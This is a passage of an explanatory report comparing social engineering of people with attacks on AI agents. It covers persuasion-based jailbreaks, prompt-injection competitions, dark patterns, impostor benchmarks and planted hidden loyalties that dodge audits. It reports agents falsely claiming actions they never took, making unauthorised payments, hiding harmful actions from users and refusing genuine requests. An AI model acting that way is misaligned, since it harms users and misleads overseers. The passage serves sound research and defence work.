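Uren also suspects that CrowdStrike may have selected its most striking results. The company gives the 27% figure for one very specific scenario and no figures for simpler mentions of Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet, which Uren assumes were less bad. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its article ends with an invitation to try its security software. Earlier publicity had led with a different result. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported that code for an Islamic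 State computer system had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Many governments besides China's regard Islamic State as an enemy, so this result is weak evidence that the party line affects the code.

Selection matters because a test of 121 variants can produce a large difference by chance. If the answers were independent, the context had no effect, and the 19% baseline also came from 250 answers, about one variant on average would still show a rise as large as the Tibet one. Such a fluke would be much rarer with a baseline from many more answers. CrowdStrike says several variants differed significantly from the baseline. If nearly all of those were on sensitive subjects, chance would be a poor explanation, but readers can't check this without the other variants' rates.

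Two studies of other models show how easily such differences arise. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that changing a single character in a request could turn secure code into vulnerable code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested whether describing the user differently affected the security of code from GPT-OSS-120B. The number of flaws ranged from 34 to 71 per description, compared with 48 when no description was given. The highest count was 48% above the baseline, but the study found no systematic pattern, so reporting only that description could have caused undue alarm.

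An independent attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes testing two of the sensitive contexts and a neutral one on 20 tasks, five times each. The testers found no noticeable difference, either in this test or in a separate set of 282 samples that a conventional program checked for flaws. According to the post, CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method, and the testers had no background in security. Their judge rated about 85% of R1's answers vulnerable even without a sensitive context, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so the two teams were probably measuring different things. With only 100 answers per context, the first test could easily have missed a rise of eight percentage points.

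The evidence for the refusals is stronger, because they are frequent, easy to recognise and consistent with other audits of DeepSeek. The effect on code is plausible but unproven. If it is real, R1 has something like a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by a truthful description of the customer. A hostile intelligence service could look for the resulting flaws in software written for Tibetan or Uyghur organisations without having created them.

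### Preferences that someone planted

Someone can plant a preference in an assistant simply by getting it to save an instruction. The "Summarize with AI" links mentioned earlier work this way. Microsoft (2026) found its 50 examples in 60 days of email traffic. Clicking a link opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains both the request for a summary that the user expects and an instruction to remember the company. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations on other subjects.

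There is good evidence of intent in this case, because the companies' own links contained the requests. Free tools for making the links advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". All the companies were real businesses, and one of them sold security products. There is much less evidence of harm. Microsoft counted attempts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

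This slant is in the assistant's saved memory, not in the model, so it is not embedded bias in the strict sense. Either way, the user sees an assistant that keeps recommending one company.

A hidden loyalty is a preference that someone has planted in a model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define it as a property that makes a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. An ordinary backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed action, but a hidden loyalty can be more flexible because the model may favour its beneficiary in situations and by means that nobody specified in advance.

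Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first examples for research, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. The models did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met those conditions, and almost never in the others. Auditors who questioned the models found nothing when they didn't know which politician the models favoured. Even when they knew, their best method worked in only 17% of attempts.

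Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model could pick out the planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it became less precise as the share fell. Tools that examine a model's internal activity may also help. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues in which such tools could reveal a model's hidden objective, but asking the model directly never revealed it. Both methods need access that a firm renting a commercial model does not usually have, so the firm has to rely on the developer to check. Researchers built these models deliberately for study, so the results are not evidence that any product on sale has a hidden loyalty.

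### Habits and prejudices in people

People also have biases that a fraudster can exploit without having created them. The Arup employee trusted familiar faces on a video call, as nearly everyone does, so the fraudsters only had to supply those faces. Shoppers favour products near the top of a page and products endorsed by the platform, and Allouah and colleagues point out that their agents did too. The agents' sensitivity to price was also broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. But the models differed so much from one another that most must differ from people in the strength of their preferences.

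The pattern that CrowdStrike reported is closer to prejudice. A builder who dislikes a client may do careless work on the client's house without deciding to, and a burglar may later find the badly fitted lock. An investigator who assumed a conspiracy would be wrong, because the burglar neither caused the builder's prejudice nor employed the builder, but the lock would still need to be replaced.

A model with a hidden loyalty is like a purchasing officer who secretly works for a supplier, except that the model receives no payments for an investigator to trace. The investigator has to find evidence in the model's training or get it from the people who planted the loyalty.

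Agents' biases are easier to study than people's. A swindler usually has to learn a clerk's habits from a distance, and a clumsy test may alert the clerk. Anyone with access to the model behind an agent can test it privately thousands of times, then use what they learn on every firm whose agent runs on that model. A model update can suddenly make that knowledge out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference had switched from the bottom row of the page to the top.

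## Do the persuasion tactics that work on people work on AI models?

The comparison between an agent and a deceived employee predicts that the same pressures should work on both. Psychologists already have a standard list of such pressures. Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, set out seven principles of persuasion in the book *Influence*. Each is a finding about people:

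- Authority: people tend to do what experts and officials tell them to do.
- Commitment: someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to someone they like, such as someone who has praised them.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Scarcity: an offer seems more valuable when supplies or time are running out.
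- Social proof: people decide how to behave by looking at what others like them are doing.
- Unity: people favour those they regard as their own, such as relatives.

The restructuring email used several of these, including authority and, with its deadline, scarcity.

### Persuading a chatbot to break its rules

Cialdini is a co-author of the largest test of these principles on AI, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances, which the models are supposed to refuse. For each principle they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and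 tone that did not. They ran every combination 500 times:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

Another language model graded the answers, and human raters checked a sample. The models complied at least partly in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt | Difference (points) |
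|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so that a change in either direction would be visible. The 35.3% therefore doesn't show how often these models normally help with such requests.

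Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although the models and substances were the same. Supposedly neutral differences in wording and format could therefore matter more than persuasion, which added 16 percentage points on average. This is a good reason to accept the researchers' warning that their results do not rank the persuasion principles.

A particular wording can also have a much larger effect than the average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% when it came from "your sister".

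An earlier version of the study found a larger effect in an older model. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. The model agreed to the harsher insult 19% of the time, but always agreed if it had already called the user a milder name. The newer models seem harder to persuade, but the 2026 study also used more difficult requests, so the two increases are not directly comparable.

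Newer models sometimes detect that a user is trying a persuasion tactic. Meincke and Shapiro told PsyPost that compliance rates "plummet" when this happens (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). They compare this to people, who also resist persuasion that they recognise.

Both studies are about jailbreaking, because the user did the persuading. The models had no tools and could only produce text, so nobody lost money or data. The results show that these pressures push models in the same direction as people, but the researchers did not put the same requests to people, so we can't tell whether the effect is equally strong.

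### Persuasive text aimed at agents

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested the seven principles on agents, with a third party as the attacker. They planted persuasive text on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon, and gave each agent an ordinary task there. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Across six models, 25% of 3,780 attempts succeeded, with success rates from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

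Each principle featured in 540 attempts. Social proof and commitment each succeeded just under a third of the time, and unity came last at 18%, although it had the second-largest effect in the PNAS study. Every planted text combined one of the principles with a known technique for manipulating language models, so the experiment can't show how many clicks a plain instruction would have produced. Whether the attack used a button or a link mattered more than which principle it used. In a direct comparison on one task, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% of the time with a button and 9% with a link.

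Matched comparisons give clearer evidence about individual tactics. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had agreed to help another agent with a limited part of a briefing. The second agent then proposed releasing the briefing, although the user had not approved its release. The first agent requested the release in 26 of 60 cases when the proposal did not mention the earlier agreement, and in 58 of 60 when it cited the agreement as a reason.

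The same study found no effect from claims of authority, but its test of unauthorised requests left little room for one, because the agent made the request every time even without the claim. A second study, Boots (2026), *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested something close to social proof. Agents wrongly treated an unsupported claim as verified in 78.3% of cases when several services repeated it and in 75.0% when only one did, which is not a reliable difference.

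The effect of authority varies widely between experiments. Authority added ten percentage points in the PNAS study but only about four in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test with work emails. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), fake trusted identities were among the most effective tactics, succeeding more than 80% of the time against web agents running on the older GPT-4o.

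A persuasion tactic can make an argument less effective, depending on the model. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to change three small models' positions on controversial subjects. With GPT-4.1 nano, arguments that used a tactic, such as an expert's endorsement or urgency, produced a lasting change in 63% to 69% of trials, compared with 52% for arguments without one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the argument without a tactic worked 87% of the time, and adding a tactic reduced this to between 66% and 81%.

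### An impostor who wants the user's money

The *SEA* benchmark (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to an ordinary confidence trick. Each agent looks after an imaginary user's money and personal data through simulated banking, shopping, messaging and other applications. GPT-5.4 plays an impostor posing as, for example, a relative or colleague, who can reach the agent only by sending messages. The impostor builds trust, introduces a problem, asks for a small amount and then for more. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information.

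The benchmark covers 8 areas of life, with 5 scenarios in each, 4 levels of difficulty and 2 languages:

8 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 320 tasks.

At the two easier levels, the agent can check the story. For instance, if the supposed mother says she is in hospital, the agent can call the real mother, who will say she is fine. At the third level, the impostor knows more about the user and nobody answers the agent's calls. At the fourth, accomplices answer and confirm the lie.

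The impostor deceived all 11 models at least some of the time. In Chinese, its success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, where GPT-6 was not tested, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Models often did much better in one language than the other. As the defending agent, GPT-5.4 failed in 18.1% of Chinese tasks and 43.1% of English ones, while Gemini 3.1 failed in 52.5% of Chinese tasks and 38.8% of English ones. The team wrote separate stories for each language, so the language itself may not be the cause.

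Every model checked fewer than 32% of the claims it could have verified, and the average in Chinese was about 14.5%. Agents also often said they had done something when they had not. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such false statements in 160 Chinese tasks. One agent said it had called the police but had not used any tool to do so. Users who read only the conversation would think their agent was far more careful than it was.

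Some of these failures may have had little to do with persuasion, since an agent that pays nearly anyone who asks needs little persuading. He and colleagues also gave the agents genuine requests from real contacts. Qwen3-8B, Seed-2.0 and GLM-5 carried out all of them but verified at most 12.5% before acting. GPT-5.4, by contrast, refused 45% of the genuine requests, so part of its resistance to fraud was a general reluctance to pay.

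The quality of the story still made a large difference. Against Qwen3-8B, attacks planned by people with advice from fraud specialists succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set of attacks planned by a language model. The models' plans tended to start with requests for unrealistic amounts and to include facts that did not match the user's records. Believable details and gradually increasing requests therefore seem to help against agents, as they do against people, though the two sets of attacks also differed in other ways.

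The team's companion benchmark, *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested seven newer models with a different AI attacker that could also send forged images, documents and websites. It reports success rates from 7.1% against Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer agents checked claims far more often than the older ones. In one part of the study, the forgeries raised the share of claims that agents checked from 54.7% to 65.1%, but the attacks' success rate also rose, from 19.9% to 29.2%.

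Checking more sources may not help if an attacker controls all of them. In one case, an attacker controlled a travel offer's screenshot, brochure, app and website. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the four, found that they matched, and paid. The Arup fraud worked in much the same way.

In both benchmarks, an AI played the attacker and the applications, money and victims were simulated. A human scammer might do better or worse, and a real bank might delay a payment or ask for a second form of identification. The percentages are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but not for predicting how often real agents will lose money.

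### Deception and injected commands

SEA also ran every task in a version where the impostor added direct commands to the false story, such as an order for the agent to disregard its safety rules. SEA uses "prompt injection" only for these commands, which is a narrower meaning than the one used so far. The table gives the attack success rate for four of the models.

| Model | Chinese, story only | Chinese, with commands | English, story only | English, with commands |
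|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The commands made GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 much more vulnerable but more than halved the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in Chinese. The researchers think Opus became more defensive once it detected the commands. Similarly, a swindler who interrupts a convincing story with a crude demand may put the victim on guard.

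An agent can therefore resist lies well but commands badly, or the reverse. The clearest example is GPT-5.4 with extra safety instructions, which fell for only 0.6% of the Chinese stories, but for 45.0% once the impostor added commands. A firm that tested it only against deception would have concluded that it was almost immune.

He et al. describe the two abilities as "orthogonal", meaning unrelated, which is probably too strong. In Chinese, the four models most vulnerable to the false story alone were also the four most vulnerable to the story combined with commands. The benchmark also never tested commands without a false story, so it did not measure resistance to commands separately.

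The commands often reduced the amount stolen even when they increased the number of successful attacks. The average loss for Qwen3-8B fell from ¥3,536 per task to ¥891. The researchers explain that a command tends to get a quick, small payment or a refusal, and both cut short the slow build-up to larger sums.

### Why would persuasion work on a model?

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. They suspect that models learn to respond to it from human writing, which contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and treating relatives generously. A model that has learned to continue such text may produce the usual response to a social cue without feeling any pressure. They add that developers then train models on human ratings, which reward polite and cooperative answers.

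The first part of this explanation fits particularly well with a result that Meincke and Shapiro described in Dolan's interview. They said that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following other people, but until recently it contained very few of anyone following AIs. A model with a general tendency to please the user should have responded to both surveys.

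The evidence on training comes mostly from studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training. In one test of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, sycophancy was 52.9% after the model had learned only to continue text. It rose to 83.9% after training on example answers and to 87.9% after training on people's preferences between answers. This suggests that human text and training to be helpful both contribute, but human ratings are not the main cause.

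Other studies disagree about where sycophancy begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that early evidence of it in models trained only to continue text did not hold up in OpenAI's models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work on a narrower behaviour, abandoning a correct answer when the user challenges it. This was largely absent before the later stages of training and present afterwards. Agreeing with an opinion and giving in to a challenge may have different causes, and neither is quite the same as being tricked into paying an impostor.

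Models and people may also respond alike for unrelated reasons, and commitment is the most likely example. A person who has agreed to a small request may agree to a larger one to avoid seeming inconsistent. When a model agrees to a small request, the exchange also leaves an example of compliance in the context, which makes another compliant answer more likely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which hundreds of such examples weakened a model's refusals.

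This could explain the large commitment effect in the PNAS study, where the control conversation contained no earlier request. It does not fully explain the release experiment by Boots, because both conditions had the earlier agreement in the context and differed only in the appeal to it. Boots warns that even this result does not show that the model has a human-like wish to be consistent.

Direct comparisons also suggest that the resemblance between how models and people judge arguments is limited. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments were persuasive. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility.

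*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that older models' responses depended more on similarities in wording than on differences in meaning. For example, people rated campaigning to release rightly convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongly convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally.

These explanations can all be true at once, and how much each contributes may differ from one tactic to another. Patterns learned from human text seem the most likely explanation for the survey result, and examples already in the context may explain much of the commitment effect. Nobody has settled the question, partly because the persuasion experiments all used fully trained models. Running the same matched prompts on one model after each stage of its training would show when each effect appears.

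Until then, Cialdini's list is useful for choosing attacks to try on an agent, but it doesn't reliably predict which will succeed. A fraud trainer can assume that a tactic that fools one new clerk will probably fool others, but someone testing agents has to test each model separately, because even two models from the same year may respond differently.

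## Who is deceived more often, people or AI agents?

Many experiments measure how often agents are deceived, but few test people on the same tasks. The most direct comparisons use dark patterns, because researchers can show the same manipulative web page to a person and an agent and compare what they do. In the largest of these studies, the tricks worked on agents about twice as often as on people. The large tests of prompt injection included only agents, so they can't show by themselves who is deceived more often.

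### The same websites for both

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 700 web tasks, each with a dark pattern. The researchers generated 600 on artificial websites and based the other 100 on saved copies of real websites. In a typical task, the user wants a cheap bouquet and the site has already ticked the box for premium shipping. Every task could be completed while avoiding the trick.

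The researchers recruited 200 people online and did not tell them about the dark patterns. The participants worked through 600 generated tasks and 1,000 runs of the real tasks, with the same instructions and possible actions as the agents. Six agents tried each task ten times.

In the generated tasks, the trick worked on people 31.0% of the time and on agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time. On the real sites, it worked on people 33.4% of the time and on agents 55.0% to 71.4%. Cuvin and colleagues also made a version of each generated site without the trick. On those versions, people and agents completed almost every task and never ended up with the unwanted result, so general difficulty using websites doesn't explain the gap.

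The size of the gap depends on the trick. The table gives the share of generated tasks in which each kind worked.

| Trick | People | Agents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden extras, such as an item the site adds to the basket | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Obstruction, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
| Forced action, such as an account the user doesn't really need | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |
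| Misdirection, such as a confusingly worded question | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| False urgency, such as a countdown | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| False signs of popularity, such as invented reviews | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |

People fell for hidden extras slightly more often than the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3. Few people fell for false signs of popularity, but every agent did at least 60% of the time. The near-tie on hidden extras may be partly due to how the generated sites hid them, because people fell for them only 31.2% of the time on the real sites.

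Some of the agents' failures are debatable. One task asked for the "best" air fryer and counted buying the one promoted in a pop-up as a failure. A buyer who knows nothing else about the products might reasonably treat popularity as evidence of quality. Accepting a charge the buyer didn't ask for is a clearer failure. The human participants earned an hourly wage and had none of their own money at stake. If that made them careless, real shoppers would do better, and the gap between people and agents would be wider.

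Cuvin and colleagues tested two kinds of warning on four of the agents. A general description of dark patterns reduced their success rate by 12 percentage points on average, and a warning about the specific kind on the page reduced it by 28.6 points. With the specific warning, dark patterns still worked on GPT-5 in 39.4% of tasks, compared with 31.0% for people who had received no warning.

### Do more capable agents resist better?

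In two of their three tests, Cuvin and colleagues found that tricks worked more often on models that were larger or could reason for longer. In the Qwen2.5-VL family of open models, the tricks worked on the smallest version about 40% of the time and on the largest 73.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from about 38% to 71.2% when the researchers let it reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 256. Longer reasoning made little difference with o3, where the rate stayed between 67% and 70%.

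The air fryer task shows how more reasoning can make an agent easier to deceive. With the short limit, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different product. With the long limit, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of quality, and bought the promoted fryer.

But an agent can't fall for a trick that it never reaches. The smallest Qwen model finished only 11.7% of the tasks, so some of its apparent resistance was probably incompetence. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on four artificial websites, without human participants, and found that a single dark pattern worked 41% of the time on average. The two most susceptible agents, at 72.3% and 69.3%, were also among the best at finishing ordinary tasks. The researchers also watched recordings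 of weaker agents that had neither finished the task nor fallen for the trick. Some had got stuck in a loop, and others had failed before they reached the page where the trick would have mattered.

The same problem affects the two agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built specifically to operate computers. Cuvin and colleagues tested them on 60 tasks, and the tricks worked 46.6% and 41.7% of the time, less often than on the six main agents. But both also failed many of the tasks outright.

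A more capable agent therefore seems to get further into the website, where the tricks are, and in some cases has more opportunity to reason its way into a bad choice. Newer models don't always do worse, though. The tricks worked less often on GPT-5 (70.8%) than on the older GPT-4o (78.5%). All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the agents on sale at the end of 2026.

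### What happens when a person supervises

The gap was much narrower in a smaller study. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and tested six agents and 22 people on them. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent in the other eight.

People working alone fell for about 28% of the tricks, averaging the 16 tasks equally. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for 6 of the 16, or 38%. OpenAI's Operator fell for none. It avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user in the other five, which counts as a success only if the user then answers correctly.

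The two studies disagree about false popularity claims. These worked on GPT-4o 90% of the time in the *DECEPTICON* tasks, but GPT-4o and the other five agents all avoided them in the other study. This may be because those agents tended to take the first acceptable option, so a misleading label on another product had no effect on them. Tang and colleagues found that agents often avoided a trick without showing any sign that they had noticed it. An agent that scores well this way could lose that advantage if the website's layout changed.

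People and agents also failed for different reasons. When a site slipped a second item into the basket, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate but checked out anyway. 70% of people corrected it. People's mistakes came more from habit. Several skimmed each page for anything that stood out, and some created an unnecessary account because other websites had always required one.

In the supervised tasks, participants watched recordings of Operator and could pause the recording or skip the task, but not take over. The average avoidance rate rose from 72% to 85%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but by their figures it helped in ten. The avoidance rate was 100% in both conditions for four tasks and fell with supervision in the other two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a task's rate by about nine percentage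 points.

Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often abandoned a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided the dark pattern without noticing it. They reported noticing fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone. They tended to look only at what the agent was doing, and one said of the products Operator had passed over, "I did not even see other ones."

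The five tricks that had made Operator stop and ask were also the five that supervisors avoided least often. Operator was right to refer these decisions to a person, but the person often approved them. For example, only a third of supervisors avoided the trick that disguised important information, and a quarter avoided the one involving an unnecessary account.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

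Unlike dark patterns, which are meant for people but also reach agents, prompt injection is aimed at agents, and its success rates look very different. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a competition with a $40,000 prize pool. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal it in its final message.

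The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini in all 37. When the researchers tried 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time.

Those models also date from 2025. Newer figures come from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. Schneier (2026) quotes most of the results below in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Each figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

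| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with a single attempt. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on this benchmark. Anthropic has since released the 5.2 models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

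These rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% is not directly comparable with the 3.77% average from OpenAI's own tests because it is the result of 15 attempts on a different benchmark.

The number of attempts makes a very large difference. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after 100 would be

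1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99, or 99%.

The real figure is well below that. Nearly every attack probably fails in some scenarios, while in others one soon succeeds, so repeated attempts help an attacker a lot, but not in every case.

Safeguards outside the model, such as software that scans incoming text, also reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against the model alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.4% when improved safeguards were added. VentureBeat reported that when the later Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same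 model succeeded.

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That is an improvement on earlier models, but it doesn't prove immunity. By a standard rule of thumb, zero failures in 129 independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ 129, or 2.3%. Attackers may also invent methods that the test scenarios didn't cover.

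### Why phishing click rates are not comparable

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and count how many people click. Comparing that percentage with the 0.2% for Opus 5 would mean very little, because the two numbers measure such different things.

People and agents are tested on different tasks. In a prompt injection test, the agent always reads the attacker's text, because the researchers put it in material the agent needs for its task. An employee in a phishing test may delete the email unread, or never see it, and still count as having resisted. The employee can also ask a colleague whether the message looks odd, an option the agents in these tests generally lacked.

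The attackers put in different amounts of effort. An employer typically sends one email to thousands of people, knowing little about what each of them is working on. Entrants in the competition could see the agent's conversation, knew exactly which action they had to bring about, and could revise a failed attempt and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn with the agent, and warn against reading them as the frequency of successful attacks in the real world. Opus 4.5 received roughly 12,000 attempts, and few employees have ever faced that many phishing emails revised for them personally.

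The least visible difference is how each test defines failure. A phishing test usually counts a click, even if the employee then becomes suspicious and closes the page. The competition counted only completed attacks, and in most scenarios only those that the agent did not disclose to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official failure rate of 8.5%.

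The denominator matters too. Entrants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the competition counted those trials as attempts. Dividing the successes by submissions alone gives a much higher rate:

8,648 ÷ 271,588 ≈ 3.2%, but 8,648 ÷ 67,634 ≈ 12.8%.

Results also depend on the test in other studies of agents. In *INFUSE* (2026), the attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when fixed rules did. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), attacks that tampered with the user's task succeeded against undefended agents 11.1% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% with DeepSeek V3.1. In the competition, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 1.0%. Since the rate for one model can differ elevenfold between tests, a difference of that size between a model and a workforce is weak evidence of which is easier to deceive.

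An average also means something different for people than for agents. If a firm's employees click on 5% of phishing links, a few people may click often and many may never click. If an attack works on an agent 5% of the time, the same model is giving different answers on different occasions. Training the most gullible employees could help the firm, but there is no equivalent group of agents to train.

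### What a fair comparison would need

The *DECEPTICON* study already meets several of the conditions. People and agents had the same tasks, pages and definition of failure, and both could do the work in the versions without tricks. A comparable study of fraud could give accounts clerks and agents the same week's invoices, some of them false, with the same supplier records and ways to check a claim. If the clerks could telephone a supplier, the agents would need a way to do so too.

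Testing people and agents with identical messages would not be enough, though, because some deceptions suit only one kind of victim. A hidden instruction to an AI system is unlikely to persuade a clerk, and a clerk may respond to a familiar voice that an agent never hears. A fairer test would give separate teams of attackers the same time, information and number of attempts, and let each team design attacks for its own target. Researchers could then report how often the same message worked on people and on agents, and how often the best message for each worked.

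The test should measure the harm itself, such as money leaving the account, rather than a click or a suspicious sentence. It should also include honest requests, as the SEA benchmark did, because an agent that refuses everything can't be defrauded but is useless.

The people should be doing their usual work under their usual pressures, without knowing which day they will be tested. The agents should be current products with their normal safeguards switched on. The researchers should repeat each case often enough to see how much the results vary. Testing people and agents together would also be useful, since many firms will have a clerk approving an agent's payments.

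Finally, the study would have to report how many hostile messages each side handles as well as the success rate per message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud works on a clerk 2% of the time and on an agent 0.2% of the time. If the clerk meets 5 attempts a month and the agent meets 100, the expected number of successful frauds is

5 × 0.02 = 0.1 for the clerk, and 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 for the agent.

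The agent would be ten times harder to deceive on each attempt, and the firm would still lose money through it twice as often.

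## Where does the comparison with social engineering break down?

OpenAI treats prompt injection as a form of social engineering. Critics of this view consider it a software flaw that only resembles social engineering. The disagreement affects who should fix the problem and whether to expect a complete fix.

### The case for the comparison

When OpenAI updated the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser in December 2025, it wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company hoped that users would eventually trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

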